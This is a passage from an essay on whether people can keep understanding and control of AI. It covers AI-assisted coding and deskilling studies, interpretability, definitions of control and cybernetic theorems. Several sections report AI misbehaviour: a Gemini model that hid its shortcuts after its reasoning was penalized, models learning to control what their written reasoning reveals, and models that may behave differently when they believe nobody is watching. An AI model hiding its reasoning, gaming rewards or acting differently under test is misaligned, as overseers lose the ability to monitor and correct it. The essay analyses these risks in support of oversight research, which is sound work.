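This is a reasonable test of whether an author can explain the parts of a proof and why it works, but it isn't strict, because nobody can ask questions during a recording and a clever author could learn an AI-written script. The new rules also didn't keep the number of submissions down. The two previous conferences each had about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

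### Code that fewer people read

Mathematicians can hold off using a theorem while they try to understand it, but companies generally put new software to use straight away, so people are already using the product when any gaps in understanding appear.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and at most companies a second programmer reviews it before it takes effect.

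Output per developer roughly doubled. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

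These percentages don't show how fast the total number of changes was growing. Combined with that growth, they imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The company's programmers couldn't keep up with the growth, rather than having become lazy.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which he and his colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures are short-term and would miss problems such as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, so the decline in human review affected all code. This was also a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for it, so others may have changed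 less.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader survey of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, suggests a similar trend. Over the whole period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. For the most automated group, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% even before AI agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

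A code reviewer used to be the second person to think a program through, because the author had already done so while writing it. If AI writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely, unless the developer who asked for it has done so.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered twelve questions about their own code and then extended it without the agent.

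Students with the agent did better on the original task but much worse on the questions, although the agent had shown them each edit and summarised what it had done. They scored only slightly higher than the others on the extension task, and lower once the researchers allowed for the agent users' better starting code. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. Students who used the agent said they understood their code less well but still preferred working that way because it was quick and easy.

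### What people learn and what they forget

Failing to understand one program may not matter much to someone who could work it out when they needed to. It matters more if people never gain that ability, or lose it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers still learn when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They randomly gave half an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the assistant had no effect. That group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap in scores was on questions about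 finding errors, probably because the group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

What people asked the assistant to do seems to have made a large difference:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
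| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. But it is encouraging that the two people with the highest average score let AI write their code, as the four in the table's first row did, and then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked. Shen and Tamkin expected AI agents to impair learning more than their chat assistant did, because users don't have to think as much when using an agent.

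Medicine provides evidence about people who already had the skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

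A fall of six percentage points would mean many missed growths, but this was not a randomized experiment. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have been more hurried. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over more than two thousand examinations each. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when nothing on the screen was prompting them, a habit that could wear off. In either case, they still knew what an adenoma is. Their ability to spot one suffered, which can happen even to someone who can explain everything about adenomas.

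The studies show that AI can weaken learning, and perhaps practised skill, in particular settings, but they don't show that whole societies are becoming less capable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data can't settle that question, because records of AI use show what people produce with it, not what they could do without it.

### How well people understand AI itself

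In every example so far, people could understand more if they put in the time. Programmers can read the code, and number theorists have begun to work through the proof. The models that do this work are harder to understand, because nobody wrote down the reasons for what they do.

Engineers design the structure of an AI model and the procedure for training it, and they understand both quite well. During training, a computer makes a vast number of small adjustments to billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model's output gets closer to what the engineers want. No person decides what any one weight is for, so breeding is probably a closer precedent for training than engineering is. An engineer can look up every weight and repeat any multiplication by hand, but this does little to explain a model's answer, just as a list of a person's nerve impulses would do little to explain what they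 said. People can use a model, predict some of its behaviour and describe its smallest parts, but they mostly can't explain why it does what it does.

Interpretability research tries to supply the missing explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a small Claude model arrived at particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the suspected cause produced the predicted effect, which is good evidence that the explanation was correct.

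They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it incorrectly described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning to add.

In March 2025, the researchers judged that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. That model was far less capable than those of late 2026. Later in 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would concentrate on partial methods that help with specific safety problems.

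Nobody knows whether such a model always has a full explanation. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising thing a computation does has a good explanation. He used the history of mathematics to argue that people might also be able to find these explanations efficiently. If he is right, AI models may be opaque only in the way that aspirin was before 1971, when its effects had an explanation that people hadn't yet found. But his evidence so far concerns simple systems, and he wrote that explaining the complex behaviour of neural networks would be a major advance.

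In the meantime, researchers have relied heavily on a simpler source, the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they answer. The addition example is a reason not to trust everything a model writes about how it reached an answer. But when a model needs written notes to solve a hard problem, those notes must contain at least some of its real reasoning, so they can be more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards.

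That source is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models can solve a growing number of hard problems without writing out their reasoning. It also found that they have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals. The institute concluded that no other method could yet fully replace reading this reasoning.

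Developers can also spoil written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a case in which Google's engineers wanted to discourage a model from taking illegitimate shortcuts in its tasks, but in one training run the penalty mistakenly applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, while the share of its shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who had read only the reasoning might have thought the problem was largely solved. Google cites the episode to explain why it avoids penalizing what models write in their reasoning. This precaution can prevent one way of losing information about how a model reasons, but it doesn't help with problems the model can solve without writing anything down.

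Some evidence suggests that people can learn from machines that surpass them, even without fully understanding how the machines work. The board game Go is the best-documented case, because AI overtook the best human players in 2016 and records of earlier games go back a long way. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Better play doesn't prove better understanding, since players can copy a program's moves without knowing why they work.

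In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, for ideas that human games seemed to lack. To see whether people could learn them, they chose positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four leading grandmasters, first as puzzles and then with the program's own moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions that called for the same ideas. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice alone might account for some of the improvement. The researchers did not explain the ideas in words, so the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common.

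## What it means for people to be in control

Grandmasters lose to chess programs, but they still decide when to play one, what to learn from it and when to switch it off. In an everyday sense, they are in control. Whether people could stay in control alongside minds that were better at everything depends on what "control" means, and much of the writing about losing control to AI never defines it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and propose a definition.

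One definition of control is the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone ..." and to reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Someone who sets out to win the lottery isn't in control even if they win, because they couldn't do it reliably. What counts as plausible or reliable depends on the case. For example, landing on the Moon became an attainable goal only by the middle of the twentieth century. Anything that sets goals can be in control, including a company, a scientific community or an AI system that behaves as if it had goals, whether or not it is conscious.

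### Four conditions

Chin and colleagues argue that being in control takes four things. A town that wants to stay dry beside a river can illustrate them:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** The council must be able to agree on a plan, and to change it if the plan fails. If a flood wall proves too expensive, the council might move the lowest street instead.
- **A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.** Gauges measure the river, an engineer decides whether to close the gates, a crew closes them, and the gauges show whether it helped.
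- **Requisite variety.** The town needs enough different responses, strong and fast enough, for the floods that actually come.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** If the council pays a contractor for each sandbag, the contractor must still want to put the bags where the water will rise and not where they are easiest to unload.

People can often achieve a larger goal by changing a smaller one. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can still have a holiday by changing route or booking a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original route.

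The last two conditions can conflict. A delivery company that scripts every turn will keep its drivers in line with its plans, but they won't be able to get round a closed road. For this reason among others, Chin and colleagues think nobody ever has complete control. They compare being in control to herding sheep with a dog, where the shepherd moves the flock without directing each animal.

By this definition, a prisoner who wants only what the prison already allows is, oddly, in control, because they set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. So are the people in *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned to like what they get. A better measure would also count the goals that someone could have reached if they had wanted to. The prisoner does badly by this measure, because they could have achieved almost nothing else they might have wanted.

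### How many responses are enough

The condition of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law describes how far a given number of responses can reduce the number of different outcomes.

Suppose a current carries a ferry downstream by a whole number of metres from 1 to 12. The pilot sees the current's strength and then chooses one of four rudder settings, which bring the ferry back by 0, 3, 6 or 9 metres. With any one setting, different currents leave the ferry in different places, so at most four currents can lead to the same landing place, one for each setting. The twelve currents must therefore lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different landing places.

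This pilot can achieve the minimum by leaving the rudder alone when the current would carry the ferry 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream, bringing the ferry back by 3 metres when it would be carried 4, 5 or 6, and so on. The ferry then always lands 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream. To land at the same spot every time, the pilot would need twelve rudder settings.

Ashby's law is usually written with logarithms. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

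V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In base 2, the ferry's figures are 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, which is the logarithm of 3.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that, contrary to a common reading of the law, a controller does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. Some systems absorb disturbances without any active response, which is known as buffering and subtracts a further term from the right-hand side of the law's inequality. If the jetty is long enough to cover all three landing places, it doesn't matter which one the passengers reach, and four settings are enough. A bacterium can find food and avoid poison in quite a complicated environment with only two actions, making its random movements faster or slower.

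Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success either. If the four settings brought the ferry back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres, the pilot could still keep it to three landing places, but they would be 1, 5 and 9 metres downstream. With these settings, the ferry would miss the jetty whenever the current carried it 7 metres or more.

People would face far more kinds of disturbance from minds far more capable than their own. They wouldn't necessarily need a separate response to each one, because a law or a locked door can make many different acts harmless, much as the long jetty does. But a far greater mind might do things nobody had imagined, so people could not be sure their precautions covered everything. People could also use AI to respond in more ways, but this would help only if that AI's goals fitted theirs, so the condition of aligned sub-goals would become harder to meet.

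### Control over a machine

Most of the definitions that Chin and colleagues review treat loss of control as a failure to constrain or oversee an AI system. Their own definition depends on whether people can still get what they aim for. People can have either kind of control without the other. In Bostrom's story of the uploads, each upload controls the modules it hires but not what its society turns into. A shepherd can get the flock home without controlling any particular sheep.

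Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, makes a related distinction between direct and indirect control. You control a car directly when you turn the wheel, and indirectly when you tell a chauffeur where to go. You can't simply decide to be in a good mood, but you may be able to bring one about by going for a run. Nyholm lists five aspects of control over a thing:

- whether it follows your values or instructions
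- how well you understand it
- whether you can monitor it
- how precisely and how often you can intervene
- whether you can change or stop it

Different people may have different kinds of control over the same technology. The owner of a self-driving car can stop it, but only its manufacturer can change how it drives. Control can also be more or less robust. For example, a skilled driver keeps control in bad weather, when a less skilled one might lose it.

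The best-known standard for control over machines is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects.

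A system can track some of a person's reasons and miss others. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, separates moral reasons such as obeying traffic rules, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly while failing their more distant ones. For example, an AI assistant might send only emails its user has approved and still gradually damage a friendship the user wanted to keep.

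*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also reports an argument that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, even when they act on others. By this standard, a car that obeyed a driver who wanted to run somebody over would not be under meaningful human control. The driver would still be in control under Chin and colleagues' definition, which applies whether or not the person's goal is good.

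Writers differ about what tracing requires. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) requires only that people be able to trace responsibility for a system's behaviour to somebody. The original account, as quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), seems to require more. It says that systems which don't trace back to some person's understanding and endorsement are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". Writers also disagree about who that person should be. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains that if a system's operators are not at fault, responsibility may pass to designers who failed to understand what they were building.

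This standard works best for something with clear boundaries. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives a drone and a tank as examples of the systems Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind. The future of humanity has no clear boundaries and no designer. A country could have all its army's drones under meaningful human control and still lose the war, and with it the ability to decide anything. The Minds in Banks's Culture may well meet the standard's tracking condition, because they respond to what people care about, but no human understands them well enough to answer for what they do.

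### Who is in control, and of what

Chin and colleagues conclude that any statement about control should specify who has it and at what level. They rank goals from day-to-day operations up to long-term strategy, with ideals above that. A goal's rank depends on whose it is. Hiring one driver is routine for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a major decision for the driver. The table gives examples at three broad levels.

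| Who | A task | A system | The long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person** | Driving home | Running a household | Hardly any control, except as a member of larger groups |
| **An organisation** | Delivering a parcel | Running a delivery network | Some, if it is a powerful government |
| **Humanity** | Eradicating smallpox | Protecting the ozone layer | In dispute |

People can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example. When the ship sank, the captain lost both the ship and his life. The surviving passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but they achieved their more important goals of staying alive and getting to America.

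The reverse can also happen. Before the collision, passengers reliably got the meals and company they chose, but they had no say in how fast the ship went through the ice. Someone who judged their control by how often they got their way that week would have rated it very high.

### A passenger, a patient and two heads of state

A passenger on a flight to Lisbon can't steer the aircraft or get off, but she is still in control of her journey because she could have chosen many other destinations and airlines would reliably have flown her there. Her control is weakest in the air. If she realizes during the flight that she should have stayed at home, she can't do much about it until she lands. If hijackers seized the aircraft and flew it to Lisbon, she would arrive as planned but would not have been in control, because they would have gone there whatever she wanted.

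A patient facing an operation can refuse it or ask for a second opinion, so she controls her treatment even if she can't follow the surgeon's reasoning. Under anaesthetic she can't set any goals. Chin and colleagues give a comatose patient as an example of someone who has lost this ability completely, and note that such a patient doesn't automatically come to harm. The patient under anaesthetic expects to get her control back, and if the surgeon tried to keep her asleep, her relatives or a court could step in. If humanity as a whole gave up control, there might be nobody else to insist on its return.

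During an epidemic, a president may understand little of the mathematics behind the forecasts. She can still decide how much hardship is acceptable to save lives, consult experts who disagree, see whether deaths fall, and dismiss advisers whose forecasts keep failing. She is in control if her advisers serve her aims. But suppose all her advice comes from one office, which offers her three plans that differ only in ways she doesn't care about and also compiles the figures she uses to judge the results. She still makes every final decision, but almost no change in her goals would affect what happens.

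No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. If a monarch signs whatever ministers present, the laws would be the same with someone else on the throne. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will actually do, and they count only the second towards requisite variety. A monarch who could refuse but never would has a power that makes no difference. The country may still be under control, because its ministers may answer to voters.

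A company can end up like this monarch, with plenty of human approval but very little control over what it publishes. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler that it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The slogan reportedly came from an AI tool. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and that some of them signed without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan afterwards, without sending it for approval.

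These cases suggest that someone is in control if, had they wanted something different, within reason, it would have happened. By this test, the ordinary passenger and the well-advised president are in control. The hijacked passenger is not, even though she gets where she wanted to go, and neither is the monarch, even though the monarch's name is on every law.

### Whether humanity ever had control

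The argument that people never had any control to lose, which Hayles's work partly supports, also comes up in debates about AI. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for it and discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who go further and call control a "fantasy". On that view, outsiders can disturb a political system or a public debate but can never command it, and should learn to work with how it already behaves. Chin and colleagues answer that the disagreement is largely about wording, because they count it as control when someone watches how a system behaves and then shapes its conditions so that it reliably moves towards that person's goals.

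That reply is fair when applied to a government or a company. It is harder to apply to humanity, which, as Chin and colleagues accept, has no central authority and no explicit objectives. They treat humanity's goals as emerging from the dealings of billions of people, and they allow observers to infer those goals from behaviour. But if we infer humanity's goals from what it does, it will seem to be in control of almost anything. For example, an observer could infer that humanity aimed to put more carbon dioxide into the air, because it has reliably done so for two centuries, but that was hardly a goal.

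Their example of the ozone layer is better evidence, because people changed course on purpose. Scientists found that certain industrial gases were destroying the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has slowly begun to recover. Humanity has managed this only occasionally, and it has also fought wars that nearly everyone would have preferred to avoid, so its control over its long-term future has been weak and inconsistent at best.

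The objection is therefore right that humanity has never deliberately steered its future along a chosen course. But people can drive events without anyone being in control of them. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, yet it consisted of human decisions, and when people disliked some of its results, they could pass factory laws and build sewers. In a posthuman era, humans would no longer make the decisions that mattered most. They would also lose the chance to do better, because even if they finally agreed on a course, they would have little power to follow it.

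### Control over others

Nyholm raises a different objection, that control isn't always good. Many philosophers think that self-control is good in itself, but it is wrong for one person to want complete control over another. So he thinks that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want to control it completely, at least because of what this symbolises. He mentions that Elon Musk, presenting plans for a humanoid robot in 2021, promised that people would be able to overpower it or run away from it. This is reassuring about a machine, but would sound sinister if said of a servant. Nyholm thinks control over some AI would be good, perhaps even in itself, if we could see it as a form of self-control.

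Nyholm's argument about humanoid robots doesn't show that people should be content to lose control. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people can be in control of their own lives without controlling anyone else. When a slave escapes, for example, the slave gains control over their own life and the owner loses control over the slave. A person could therefore agree with Nyholm about humanoid robots and still object to a future in which people had no say.

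The two kinds of control are harder to separate when people and AI share a world. If an AI had interests that mattered morally, people who decided the whole future by themselves would also be deciding the AI's future, just as a majority that sets a country's course also sets it for the minority. Nyholm's point is a stronger objection to complete human control of such an AI than to people having a share in decisions that affect them.

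### What a posthuman era would end

A posthuman era would end whatever limited control humanity has had over its long-term future, and would end it for every human group at once. If a single government or company still decided that future, the rest of humanity would have lost control, but the era would not be posthuman. Other kinds of human control could remain. People might still drive home, bring up children, run towns and switch off particular machines, and they might get what they wanted more often than they do now.

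The control people kept at lower levels would also become less secure. If a national government takes powers away from a town today, the residents can vote against that government or protest. In a posthuman era, people would run their towns only as long as the greater minds allowed it.

The test here, as it would be for votes in the Culture, is whether people would get something different if they wanted it. If people could still make the greater minds change course, the posthuman era would not have begun, even if they rarely did so. It is harder to judge whether it has begun when people have kept the formal right to refuse but have approved everything for so long that nobody knows whether a refusal would still take effect.

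## Whether control requires understanding

People control a result if they would have got a different one had they wanted it. They can do this without understanding how the result comes about, yet many people assume that anyone who stops understanding a technology will also stop controlling it. A recent version of this assumption appears in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One of their reasons, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even if people manage to build perfectly aligned AI, which pursues what the people it serves intend, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

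Altman and Brockman wrote "may", so they did not rule out that people can control some things they don't understand. The stronger claim, that control always requires understanding, depends on two premises. First, people can correct a system only if they find out in time that it is going wrong. Second, they can find this out only by understanding the system. The first premise is sound, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made a good case for it in 1960, but the second is much more doubtful.

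### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the field in which Ashby later worked. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it, so that people can always step in and change what it does. He granted that people might eventually understand every part of any machine's behaviour. But machines act much faster than people, so this understanding might come long after the machine had finished. A driver who understands the car well may still react too slowly to avoid hitting a wall. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance.

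Wiener's main example was a draughts program that IBM had developed. It used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought such machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner may know everything about making bottles and have an off switch, but without timely sales figures he doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this sort of failure to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he gets no signal from them about his position, so he can't stand up.

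Arthur Samuel, the programmer whom the draughts program had beaten, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He didn't change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work sent to a colleague, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming computers for human failings.

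Samuel was surely right that his program had no will of its own. But the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions. One would expect trouble from the subsidiary intentions, because the programmer has never seen them. Samuel's description also fits modern AI only loosely, since engineers specify how to train a model but nobody chooses its individual weights. The historical record supports him better, because computers had done far more good than harm by 1981. This may be partly because people could still easily stop most of them in time.

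People can also control a machine that acts faster than they can understand it by building a brake that is just as fast. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if a broad index of share prices falls 7% below the previous day's close. The halt works even if nobody knows why the trading programs are selling. But somebody has to work out beforehand what to measure. Because the halt responds only to the index, it would do nothing about a fraud that left the index unchanged.

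### What a good regulator has to contain

Ten years after Wiener's article, Conant and Ashby (1970), who were also cyberneticians, published a theorem that seems to supply the second step. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they set out to prove that designing a regulator requires making a model, which engineers had thought optional. They also drew the corollary that the brain must model its surroundings to keep its owner alive efficiently. If having a model meant understanding, people could control only what they understood.

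The theorem uses "model" in a much thinner sense, which the ferry that illustrated Ashby's law of requisite variety can show. Suppose that each of the twelve currents is equally likely. Conant and Ashby measure success by how predictable the outcome is. In their terms, a good regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each outcome. With three equally likely landing places, the fewest the pilot can manage, H is log₂ 3. The pilot achieves this by following a simple rule:

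| Distance the current would carry the ferry | Distance the pilot brings it back |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 metres | 0 metres |
| 4, 5 or 6 metres | 3 metres |
| 7, 8 or 9 metres | 6 metres |
| 10, 11 or 12 metres | 9 metres |

The rule is the pilot's model of the river. Mathematicians would call it a homomorphic image, a simplified copy in which several states of the river share one response. A pilot with the rule written out as a table and pinned to the wheel would meet the theorem's requirements without knowing why the current varies.

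The proof has two steps. First, if a regulator's responses to the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could make outcomes more predictable by always aiming for whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. Second, if it still varies its response to a state, those responses all lead to the same outcome, and it would be simpler if it kept to one of them. The best and simplest regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state, which means it follows a table.

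The title of the 1970 paper overstates its theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. If the ferry had two identical levers that each brought it back by 3 metres, a pilot who tossed a coin to choose between them would land just as well. But the current would no longer determine which lever the pilot pulled, so this pilot would not be a model of the river.

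The measure of success also does not depend on whether the ferry reaches the jetty. The pilot whose four settings differ by only a metre also keeps the ferry to three landing places, and so scores just as well despite often missing the jetty. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original theorem assumes the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly, which people dealing with a complicated machine rarely do.

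Virgo and colleagues proved a newer theorem without this assumption. According to the theorem, an outside observer can interpret anything that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses. For this to hold for every good regulator, they had to allow trivial beliefs. A heavy stone that holds a door open in any wind would presumably qualify, with a single belief that never changes.

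Neither theorem requires any person to understand anything. The table can be inside a machine, as it is in a thermostat, and the people who benefit from it need never see it. But something in the system has to respond correctly to each situation that matters, so somebody has to find the right table or build something that can find it. Engineers may work it out from theory, and people without a theory have often found it by trial and error.

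### Horses, lithium and schoolchildren

Riders have steered horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the middle of the twentieth century, but they still have no agreed explanation of why it helps. A dose only a little above the effective one is poisonous, but doctors can manage this risk without explaining the benefit, because the level of lithium in a patient's blood predicts the harm. They test it regularly and adjust the dose.

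Chin and colleagues observe that a government or a school teacher can be in control without any of the physical means of intervention that engineers rely on. A teacher can also get a class to learn long division without having a theory of memory.

These examples show that people can sometimes control a thing without understanding how it works. They don't show that people could control a superintelligence in the same way, because the circumstances were unusually forgiving. A rider who falls off can usually get back on, and the first doctors to prescribe lithium could learn from one patient how to treat the next. Lithium also acts the same whether or not anyone is testing the patient's blood, while a superintelligence might behave differently when it is being tested.

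Some technologies behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The regulators already understood diesel engines, so more engineering knowledge would not have protected them. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring what the cars emitted on ordinary roads.

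In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people are losing the ability to find out how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher fears that further experiments will soon reveal almost nothing new about this, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. "Almost nothing" may be too strong, because interpretability researchers can sometimes examine what a model represents internally as well as what it does. But if the researcher is even roughly right, people couldn't learn to handle AI as they learned to handle horses, by seeing how they behave in ordinary conditions. They would need either a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI or checks that work whatever the system is trying to do.

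### Checking an answer that one could not have found

You can check some mathematical answers without knowing how someone found them or whether they meant to help you. You may have to try many divisors to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but if someone tells you they are 83 and 97, you can multiply them in under a minute.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a more striking example in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second, so multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Suppose someone gives you matrices A and B, along with a third matrix C that they say is the product. Freivalds's test goes like this:

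1. Toss a coin for each column of C and write down a list r of the results, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final lists differ, C is wrong. If they agree, toss the coins again and repeat.

Multiplying a matrix by a list is quick, because each row needs combining with only one column. As a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Someone hands you a C with 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists of coin tosses:

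| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test misses this error half the time, which is its worst case. If C has a wrong entry and every coin has been tossed except the one for that entry's column, the last coin decides whether the error counts towards the total for its row. The difference between the row's two totals, one from each side of the comparison, therefore depends on how that coin lands. The totals can agree for at most one of the two results, so each round misses an error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent rounds all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576.

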